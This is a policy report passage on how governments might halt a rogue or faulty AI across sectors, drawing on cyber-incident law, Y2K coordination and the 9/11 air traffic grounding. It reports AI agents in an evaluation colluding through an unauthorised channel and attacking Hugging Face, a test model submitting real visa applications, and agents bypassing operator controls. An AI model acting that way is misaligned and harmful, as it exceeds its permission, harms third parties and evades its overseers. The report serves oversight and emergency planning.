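Local power or network cuts would do little against an AI system with copies in many countries. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three more extreme options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed that the system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

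The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take about 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage would still be uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

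A worldwide internet shutdown could slow the system's spread and make it harder for the copies to coordinate. The United States might try this by interfering with how networks route traffic, disrupting the domain name system or physically disconnecting equipment. Vermeer doubts any of these would fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes and is spread across many countries.

His third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue system, either to compete with it for computing power or to hunt it down. This would be more targeted and might spare hospitals and power grids. But nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated system, and the new AI could also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide, so governments should focus on preventing that and on planning together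 beforehand.

### Who else would lose service

Broad cuts are dangerous because the people they are meant to protect depend on the same electricity and networks as AI systems do. When most of Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, trains stopped, card payments failed and hospitals switched to generators, while large data centres mostly kept running on backup power. A deliberate blackout could likewise shut shops and strand passengers well before it stopped an AI system.

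An outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers on 8 July 2022 gives some idea of what a network cut would do. It affected more than 12 million customers, interrupted debit payments across the country and left some people unable to call the emergency services. Rogers's engineers relied on the company's network to talk to one another, so they had trouble coordinating the repair. Officials and engineers responding to a rogue AI could face the same problem if they shut down the networks they were using.

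The consequences of a cut are likely to grow as more essential services depend on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) says that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company that plans its repairs with a hosted model could lose access to the model in a network cut, just when it needs to restore power.

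Gruetzemacher would reserve the shutdown of critical infrastructure for the gravest class of incident, in which the alternative is an existential catastrophe. He warns that such a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, so he wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity in advance. These preparations would save lives and make it easier for officials to order a drastic shutdown if one were needed.

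## Can the system for responding to cyber incidents serve for AI emergencies?

Governments have spent years preparing for flaws in widely used software, which can affect thousands of organisations at once. The US system for responding to cyber incidents already connects hospitals, banks and power companies with investigators and technical specialists, so officials would probably turn to it first in an AI emergency. It is good at spreading warnings and sending help, but it gives almost nobody the power to make a company switch something off.

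### Who does what in a cyber incident

President Obama set out the basic arrangement in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the equipment they control. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health and safety. Neither definition requires an attacker, so the faulty update in the running example could qualify as significant if it affected enough hospitals and banks, even though it would probably not count as a grid security emergency.

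PPD-41 divides the government's response among three lead agencies. The FBI leads the investigation and tries to identify and disrupt whoever is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security leads the technical help for victims, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence collects and analyses intelligence. A private company that suffers an incident manages its own recovery, typically without government involvement.

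In a significant incident, the agencies work through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior National Security Council officials can create one, as can any two of the agencies that usually take part. The agencies must form one if the incident affects certain infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. The group can include companies, state governments and foreign partners. However, under PPD-41, the group is "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". An agency that lacks the power to order a hospital to disconnect an AI agent therefore doesn't gain it by joining the group.

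Each of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure also has a sector risk management agency, which knows the industry and keeps in touch with its companies. The Department of Health and Human Services is the agency for the hospital, the Treasury for the bank, and the Department of Energy for the electricity company. Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation share responsibility for the parcel carrier. CISA covers information technology, the sector where AI developers fit best. These agencies can give orders only if another law lets them.

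Companies also warn one another through information-sharing and analysis centres, most of which serve a single industry. NERC, which writes the grid's technical standards, runs the one for electricity. On the first evening of the example, the hospital might alert the information-sharing centre for health care, and the electricity company might alert NERC's. The bank would have to tell its supervisor within 36 hours of concluding that the incident was serious. If all these reports reached CISA, an analyst might notice that the trouble had started at the same hour in several industries, which would make it much easier to trace the fault to the developer.

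The reports might never reach CISA, though. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only after CISA completes the rule implementing it. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Until it takes effect, CISA can only encourage most companies to report. CISA's new reporting form should help analysts spot related incidents, but its questions cover malware, hacking techniques and insiders. A pharmacist whose AI ordering agent has started placing orders without approval may not think of that as a cyber incident.

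The national plan for how all these bodies should work together is also out of date. CISA (2023) expected to replace the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan by the end of 2024. It released only a draft that December, which CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) describes as "pre-decisional" and not the government's final position. Public comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA does not appear to have published a final version since.

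### Orders for agencies, advice for companies

CISA can give orders only to the federal government's civilian agencies. When a substantial threat to their information security arises, it can issue an emergency directive that sets out what they must do and by when. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have their own arrangements.

The best-known directive dealt with a bad software update, much like the one in the running example. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers added malicious code to updates of Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Nobody noticed for months, until the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own systems.

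The discovery became public on Sunday 13 December 2020. That night CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report by noon on Monday that they had done so. CISA did not need to know who was behind the attack to issue the order, and the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service only the following April. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group three days after the order.

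Companies that used Orion received the same information, but as advice rather than an order. Many disconnected the software anyway because they had good reason to fear the attackers. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy also took over a web address that the malicious code contacted, and used it to make the code shut itself down on many machines. This stopped more copies than CISA could have reached with an order, although it did not remove other back doors the attackers had installed. No official had to order the takeover, because the companies that controlled the address wanted to help.

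CISA could probably use the same power to make civilian agencies disconnect a dangerous AI model. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to comply, but a private hospital could keep using the model.

| Body | Job in a cyber incident | Whom it can order to stop using a system |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate and disrupt attackers | Nobody directly, but the Justice Department can ask a court |
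| CISA | Help victims and warn others | Federal civilian agencies |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Collect and analyse intelligence | No private company |
| Sector risk management agency | Link the government with one industry | Depends on its other legal powers |
| Cyber Unified Coordination Group | Coordinate the agencies and outside partners | Nobody |
| Information-sharing centre | Pass warnings among companies | Nobody |

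The European Union also separates coordination from command. Its plan for cyber crises, known as the blueprint and revised by member states in June 2025, has three levels. National technical teams exchange details of an attack, senior political representatives decide on a joint response, and a network called EU-CyCLONe connects the two. In this network, the national authorities that manage large cyber crises agree on what is happening and give ministers options. The network cannot give orders to companies, but an EU law known as NIS2 lets national authorities give important companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. The law also requires companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If the four organisations in the example were in four EU countries, EU-CyCLONe could help the authorities share information, but each authority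 would have to issue its own order.

### Adapting cyber plans to AI

US officials have started adding AI to this system, mainly by encouraging companies to share more information, but none of these changes lets officials order a company to stop a model. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 explains what developers and users should include when they voluntarily report an AI-related incident or weakness, and how CISA will pass the information on. CISA prepared it after two exercises with companies in 2024. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government proposed an information-sharing centre for AI and told CISA to revise its incident-response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult their chief AI officers.

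The newest guidance, ten voluntary practices that CISA and two other agencies published on 16 October 2026, deals with agents that act outside their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes it as the first government guidance of this kind. It is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though deployers can use it too. The practices include limiting agents' access, running drills and building ways to stop agents quickly. The guidance also advises assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit any gaps in the organisations' controls.

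The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that bypass its operator's controls. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Unlike the computer system targeted in an ordinary cyber incident, the AI system here is the source of the trouble. But if an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the trick alone does not make the event a control incident.

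The distinction is sensible, but hard to apply in the first few hours. If the bank's agent releases suspicious payments, staff can't immediately tell whether someone has attacked it, an update has broken it, or it has failed to follow its instructions. They need to stop the payments in all three cases. A single emergency procedure would be safer, and investigators could determine the cause later.

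There is still no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes an emergency, a gap RAND's researchers identified in 2025. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and want developers to practise raising the alarm. Until then, officials could use PPD-41's test for a significant cyber incident. It would work reasonably well for the faulty update, because problems with drug orders and payments cause visible harm, but less well for an agent that had escaped its operators' control unnoticed and not yet done any damage.

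Gruetzemacher adapts the usual stages of cyber response to a catastrophic loss of control over AI and sorts the measures into three classes by severity. For an accidental loss of control, the lowest class relies on automatic kill switches and checkpoints where a person must approve an action. The next adds emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and the highest requires several countries to act together. If the system resists, officials would begin with closer monitoring and isolation, then shut down networks and cut off the system's computing power.

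He argues that companies and governments can set up automatic circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, while the escalating measures need approval procedures like those for national security decisions. The cyber system can help with circuit-breakers by spreading good designs and testing them in exercises. It helps much less with the escalating measures, which require someone with the authority to shut down networks or cut off computing power. CISA has no such power over private companies, although the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give it new powers.

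### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack by OpenAI's agents tested the cyber response system in July 2026. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and then moved to contain them.

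About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which investigated the incident for an August 2026 report, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. The attack could easily have looked to Hugging Face like the work of an organised group of hackers.

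| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |
| By 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |

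The attack clearly fits PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, so the FBI and CISA could have helped Hugging Face without first deciding whether a person or an AI was responsible. Their usual methods would have been less useful for stopping it. Investigators of a cyberattack often look for a criminal group or a foreign government, which they may then charge, sanction or disrupt. Here the source was an American company, OpenAI, which would have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing, so a phone call might have been enough if anyone had known to call it.

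A legal duty to report would have made little difference to the attack itself. Even if the 72-hour rule had already applied to Hugging Face and the company had noticed the first intrusion on 11 July, its report would not have been due until 14 July, the day after the attack ended. But an early report could have warned other companies, since the agents also broke into four other services.

OpenAI's reporting was also patchy. It notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident fell below the threshold in their state's law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford. That law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. It counts a loss of control as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, which presumably excludes most break-ins at a software company.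 GovAI adds that even the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

The known US government response came mostly after the danger had passed and dealt with accountability and future policy. OpenAI, not a government official, stopped the agents. This might be acceptable when the developer cooperates, but if OpenAI had refused, officials would have had no quick way to compel it under the cyber system.

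Australia reacted more strongly to the later discovery that an OpenAI agent had gained access to government data there. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including that it consider a legal duty to report AI incidents by a deadline. The prime minister also promised a new AI safety regulator. These steps should help officials learn of an incident sooner.

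### Would the Super Intelligence Force take charge?

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a White House task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The White House has released few details of the task force's powers, and nothing made public so far allows it to order a company to stop a model. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator.

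*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That gives it until about mid-February 2027. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, part of which will cover "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

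Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversaw the move of the Pentagon's classified work away from Claude, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Several of these people have relevant powers in their other jobs. For example, Hegseth can order military units to stop using a model, and Ferguson's agency can take a developer to court. The Force might help them act together, but it doesn't appear to give them new powers over companies.

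The Force's first case was small. In an Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. Anthropic disclosed them in October. The Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not identify a specific penalty.

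Michael is designing a system for developers to report incidents, and the Force is examining whether reporting should be a legal duty. By November its officials were trying to encourage reports instead of threatening companies. They urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Companies could disclose problems sooner if they had less fear of lawsuits. But the limit would also weaken one of the few ways to punish a developer that ignored a warning.

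The companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to form internal teams, hire outside auditors to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. The controls are meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so the companies have promised to take these steps, but the Force has not ordered them to.

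It is also unclear who would lead the response if an emergency began today. PPD-41 gives the FBI, CISA and Clayton's intelligence office separate jobs. In November 2026 Clayton also became acting National Cyber Director, the president's main adviser on cybersecurity, after Trump removed Sean Cairncross. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Trump's nominee for the post is Kirsten Davies, who signed the Pentagon's memo on removing Claude. The same month, the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will work with Clayton but focus mainly on criminals and foreign governments, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

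Clayton would probably convene the meeting, because he holds so many of the coordinating posts. But he would still have to ask the Commerce Department, the sector regulators or the developer to stop the model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Only Congress could give the Force lasting power to give orders to companies across the economy.

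### What carries over

Much of the cyber system would be useful in an AI emergency. It has phone lines staffed at night, trusted channels for sharing sensitive details and staff who have handled incidents affecting several industries. Companies often follow its advice without being ordered to. In December 2026, for example, US agencies and eight large technology companies jointly urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that future quantum computers can't break, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #197*. A similar joint warning could persuade many deployers to disconnect a faulty model, if the developer agreed there was a fault.

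CISA may not have enough staff for this work. It lost about a third of its staff (some 1,000 people) in 2025, and in November 2026 it was trying to hire several hundred, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Its workload is also growing because AI finds software flaws quickly. In May, acting director Nick Andersen said that "traditional mechanisms" would not keep up with the volume of newly discovered flaws, as quoted in Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026).

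CISA's new strategy, published in October 2026, could make accidents harder to handle. It gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrates on removing adversaries from important systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. That is a reasonable choice for an understaffed agency that faces hostile states. But all-hazards planning also covers accidents such as a developer's botched update, which can do as much damage as an attack.

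The cause of an outage is also getting harder to identify. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that many organisations that suffered outages in November 2026 insisted that no cyberattack was involved and blamed heavy demand from AI or hurried software repairs. They may well have been right, but an analyst at CISA would still have to distinguish a fault in a shared model from these other failures, perhaps before the developer had noticed anything wrong.

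Responders may also depend on the model they are trying to stop. Security teams increasingly use AI to search network logs and find the weaknesses an attacker has used. When the government had Mythos 5 withdrawn in June, the organisations using it lost a defensive tool. A security team could lose its main assistant this way halfway through an investigation. Keeping the model could be worse if it were deceiving its operators, because the team might be relying on it for evidence of its own behaviour. Response teams therefore need a second model from another developer, and enough practice to work without either.

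CISA's central instruction in the SolarWinds response is the hardest part to reuse for an AI emergency. It told agencies to look for certain versions of a named product, which their technicians could find on a list of installed software. No comparable public list shows which organisations use which AI model, and many agents run outside the large developers' control. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer.

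SolarWinds could also contact its customers, but in the running example the developer could reach only two of the four organisations directly. If CISA published a warning that named only the model, the hospital's staff might not realise it applied to them. Someone would have to ring the supplier of the hospital's ordering agent that evening and ask which model the agent used.

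## What does the Year 2000 repair effort show about coordination without a commander?

In the late 1990s, hospitals, banks, power companies and government offices all had to find and repair the same computer fault, the Year 2000 problem (Y2K), before 1 January 2000. No American official could order all of them to do it, but they finished most of the important repairs in time. The effort shows how much a government can achieve across many industries mainly by persuasion.

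Computer storage was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers recorded only the last two digits of a year, writing 1966 as 66. After 1999 many programs would read 00 as 1900. Suppose a pension program calculated the age of a woman born in 1930 by subtracting 30 from the current year's last two digits. In 1999 it would get 69, but in 2000 it would get minus 30 and might stop her payments.

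The Y2K problem was a common-mode failure with no single source. Unlike the agents in the running example, the affected systems shared only a decades-old programming habit, so each organisation had to search its own programs. The Social Security Administration alone had over 50 million lines of code to check. Chips that controlled some industrial equipment also had date functions. Even a repaired system could receive bad data from an unrepaired one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* pointed out, so a bank had reason to care about other banks' repairs.

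### A coordinator with no power over companies

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. The executive order, The White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), made federal agencies responsible for their own critical programs and required them to "cooperate with" the private operators of banks, telephone networks, transport and power systems. The Council's chairman, John Koskinen, oversaw the agencies' work but had no authority over companies.

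Some observers thought this was inadequate. *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998), an economist's warning about the damage Y2K might do, had a section headed "Clinton's New Council Too Weak". But Koskinen saw little use in commands. He said in Government Technology's *The Lessons of Y2K* that "we didn't have the time, even if we had the inclination," to tell people what to do.

He described his methods in *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), an article for Government Executive. He persuaded independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC to join the Council, and asked every agency to send someone who could make decisions on the spot. In one afternoon the members identified 25 areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause serious trouble, including electricity, water treatment and drug manufacturing. They then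 asked the national trade associations in each area to run a working group with a federal agency. Many associations replied that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but never organised operations. The groups eventually worked with more than 250 organisations, according to GAO's lessons-learned report, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

Koskinen also used embarrassment. He invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting with the National Governors Association, expecting that any state without a coordinator would quickly appoint one. He told governors and company presidents that they didn't need to understand the fault, as long as they asked about progress at every senior meeting.

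Persuasion worked slowly. In February 1999, a year after Clinton created the Council, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that there was still no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running. Many company boards still thought Y2K was a purely technical matter.

### Why companies needed a law before they would talk

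Soon after Koskinen started, finance and telecommunications companies told him their lawyers would not let them exchange Y2K information with competitors. The lawyers feared antitrust charges, and lawsuits if the information turned out to be wrong. Congress responded in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998).

The Act made it much harder to sue a company over an inaccurate statement about Y2K. In most cases the person suing had to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that the statement mattered and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. Competitors could work together on repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, provided they did not fix prices or organise boycotts. Agencies could ask companies for information under a promise of confidentiality, but companies could refuse.

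According to GAO, several large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences for local distributors.

A similar law could help in the running example by letting the developer warn its customers and competitors on the first evening, before it was sure of the facts. The 1998 Act mainly protected companies' statements about the fault and left them mostly liable for the fault itself. That makes it a better model than the broader limit on liability that officials of the Super Intelligence Force have urged.

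### Where the compulsion came from

The Council could be friendly partly because some of its members had the power to punish. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that there was too little time for top-down federal regulation except in industries already highly regulated. Finance was highly regulated, but small chemical producers were not.

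Banks faced the strictest supervision. The FFIEC, a joint body of the federal bank and credit union supervisors, set testing milestones, starting with a written plan due by 30 June 1998. In October it issued guidelines that turned recommendations into requirements (Mondaq, 1999). According to the OCC (1998), the supervisor of national banks, banks had to update and test their most important systems by fixed dates. A bank that failed to produce or carry out an acceptable plan risked a cease-and-desist order and fines.

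Supervisors used these powers. On 14 December 1998 the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against Zia New Mexico Bank, in the small town of Tucumcari, solely over Y2K, according to Mondaq's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations*. The FDIC, which supervised 5,867 institutions, reviewed test results from banks and from their software vendors and service providers. By September 1999 supervisors rated 99.7% of insured institutions satisfactory, according to the OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress* (1999).

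The SEC pressured companies less directly, by reminding them that securities fraud laws applied to what they told investors about Y2K and by taking action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness. This made directors pay attention, but it did not oblige companies to repair anything. Early disclosures often gave little detail, and some companies omitted Y2K because they did not consider it a material threat to their business.

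The North American Electric Reliability Council, as NERC was then called, had even less formal power, because its standards were still voluntary. It collected progress reports from utilities for the Department of Energy and published regular assessments of the industry. In April and September 1999 it ran industry-wide drills, in which utilities practised operating the grid without some of their usual communications. Utilities had good reasons to take part, because their customers and the government were watching and a failure at one company could spread to its neighbours.

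Industries also checked one another. Telephone companies assessed the power industry, and banks assessed the telephone companies. The Senate committee thought the resulting reports helped companies see that preparing on their own would not be enough.

### New Year's weekend

In June 1999, Clinton's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) created the Information Coordination Center to follow events as the date changed. The Center had about 175 to 200 staff and operated around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. Willemssen (2000), in testimony to Congress also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, explained that federal agencies, states and industry bodies reported to it twice a day, marking their services green for normal, yellow for reduced or red for significantly reduced. NERC reported on electricity. When a website claimed that a hospital's dispensing system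 had failed, a health official at the Center asked the Food and Drug Administration about it, and the agency investigated and found the claim false.

The Center was "expressly not intended to serve as a decision-making body", according to the Senate committee. It brought senior officials from many agencies together, which might have sped up their decisions in a crisis, but no crisis came. It also depended on companies' goodwill, because the government could not make them report every incident. On 3 January Koskinen said some companies were probably having glitches and not reporting them.

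The known failures were small. The Pentagon could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems and had to use backup procedures until 3 January. Equipment that warns of dangerous winds near runways stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare's contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from health care providers that had not upgraded their software.

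According to GAO, the share of critical systems at 24 major federal departments and agencies that were ready for 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K. The federal government's share was roughly $8.3 billion.

### Was the effort necessary?

Koskinen had called his post "the greatest bag holder job in the world" because people would blame him if the repairs failed and question the need for them if they worked. Many did question the need, and their best evidence came from other countries.

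From February 1999, the United Nations sponsored the International Y2K Cooperation Center, with money from the World Bank, to help national coordinators in more than 170 countries share information. The centre could not give them orders. In its final report (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000), its index of Y2K spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Critics pointed out that the results seemed about the same everywhere and concluded that the big spenders could have spent less.

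Defenders of the effort had several replies. Koskinen said that developing countries relied less on digital technology and could learn from repairs elsewhere, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2000). Lower reliance explains only part of the difference, because the index already accounts for how many automated systems a country had. The point about learning from others is stronger. In 1996 experts estimated that repairing business software would cost $1 to $2 per line and expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead, better automated tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also skip tests that others had already done. Some just set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the repair.

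The critics were probably right about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%. The case for repairing financial and administrative software is much stronger, and the misdated Medicare claims show what unrepaired programs could do. Even there, some organisations could presumably have waited and fixed whatever broke. Most of the people who defended the spending had run or overseen the work, so they had an interest in calling it necessary. But nobody knew in 1997 which repairs would prove unnecessary, and late starters saved money partly because others had already spent money finding out.

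Any AI halt that comes before serious harm will cause the same dispute, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did, because no later event can show what would have happened without the halt.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Year 2000 problem | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000 | Unknown until the trouble starts |
| Defect | Known and easy to describe | Possibly unknown for hours or days |
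| Warning | Years | Perhaps none |
| Remedy | Repair, so that the service continues | Often a halt, which interrupts the service |
| Owners | Wanted the repair | May lose money or dispute the danger |
| Behaviour of the fault | Fixed | May change if an agent works against its operators |

Much of the pressure to act came from a deadline that nobody could postpone, and Koskinen admitted that people find it easier to procrastinate over longer-term problems. His methods also took time, while a coordinator in an AI emergency might have one evening. Congress took more than eight months after the Council's creation to pass the disclosure law, even though it skipped the usual hearings and debate.

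Engineers also knew what they were looking for, so they could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether its programs failed. In the running example, nobody at the hospital could have run a comparable test for the faulty update, because nobody knew it would make the agents skip approvals.

Y2K differs from an AI halt most importantly in that the Council was not trying to take working systems away from anyone. A bank wanted its interest calculations to work in January whether or not a regulator required it. Even so, lawyers stopped companies from sharing information, and supervisors had to threaten some banks. Persuasion would probably work less well on a developer that thinks its model is safe, or on a company that would lose its main product. Y2K is therefore weak evidence that officials can manage without the power to order a halt.

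Information about Y2K also stayed useful because the two-digit date problem did not change in response to repairs. A country that started in 1999 could rely on what another had learned in 1997. An AI agent trying to avoid containment might change its methods after each countermeasure, so advice about it could be wrong within hours.

The AI problem can be easier than Y2K in one respect, because the developer of a hosted model can withdraw a faulty version from its own service in one step. Y2K was more like a fault in an open-weight model, which every holder of a copy has to fix separately.

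### Preparations that would still help

Some Y2K preparations would be useful even for a fault whose date is unknown, and the most basic is an inventory of computer systems. According to the Senate committee, many companies and agencies discovered during the repair work that their inventories were inaccurate or did not exist. They had years to correct this, but an AI fault may allow no time, so organisations would need accurate inventories beforehand. A hospital, for example, should record which firm supplied each AI agent, which model it uses, which backup model it might switch to and who can disconnect it.

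Reporting is harder to get right. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that national coordinators predicted their own countries' results better than outsiders did, and it advised people to value self-reporting. But 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on its website, although reliable news services had found some. People close to a system may know it best but have little reason to publish its failures. A legal duty to report AI incidents would therefore be better than relying on goodwill, preferably with protection like that of the 1998 Act for early statements that turn out to be mistaken.

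An AI coordinator would need Koskinen's access to the president and to regulators who could act when persuasion failed. Companies may have spoken to him more freely because he could not punish them himself, which is a reason to keep the coordinator's job separate from the regulators'. The job would also have to be permanent because AI faults, unlike the Year 2000 problem, have no end date. The Council closed at the end of March 2000, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), which made sense because its deadline had passed.

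Rehearsals reveal problems while there is still time to fix them. The Information Coordination Center's reporting system had trouble during exercises in December 1999, weeks before officials needed it. The hospital in the running example could rehearse by disconnecting its ordering agent for one evening. It would learn whether the pharmacists could still order drugs by hand, and whether the supplier kept filling orders the agent had already placed.

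## How fast could a halt across sectors be carried out?

Whether officials could halt an AI system across several industries in one evening depends on which part of the work takes longest.

A halt has six stages: detecting that something is wrong, attributing it to a cause, deciding what to stop, transmitting the halt order, executing it and verifying that it worked. In the running example, the pharmacist who questions a strange drug order has detected the fault. Attribution happens only when someone connects both the drug order and the bank's strange payments with the developer's update.

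Detection, attribution and the decision to halt mostly happen once for all organisations. After the order goes out, organisations can act in parallel, so the halt is complete only when the slowest has finished. Suppose the hospital, the electricity company and the carrier each need 20 minutes and the bank needs an hour. The average is 30 minutes, but suspicious payments keep leaving the bank for the full hour. However, a slow organisation matters only if it can still do serious harm. If the carrier were the slow one, officials could reasonably leave it until morning.

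### The grounding of US air traffic on 11 September 2001

The best precedent for a fast civilian halt comes from the FAA, which regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers seized four airliners, it cleared the airspace over the mainland United States of all commercial and private flights. Most of the times below come from the FAA's official chronology. The 8:25 and 8:28 times come from *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff report on the government's response that morning.

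| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:25 am | A controller at the FAA's Boston Center realises that hijackers have taken American Airlines Flight 11 |
| 8:28 | Boston Center tells the FAA's national Command Center |
| 8:46 | Flight 11 hits the World Trade Center's north tower |
| 9:03 | United Airlines Flight 175 hits the south tower |
| 9:04 | Boston Center stops departures in its own area |
| 9:08 | The FAA bans take-offs nationwide for flights to or through New York's airspace |
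| 9:25 | The FAA bans all civilian take-offs |
| 9:37 | American Airlines Flight 77 hits the Pentagon |
| 9:45 | The FAA orders all aircraft to land at the nearest airport |
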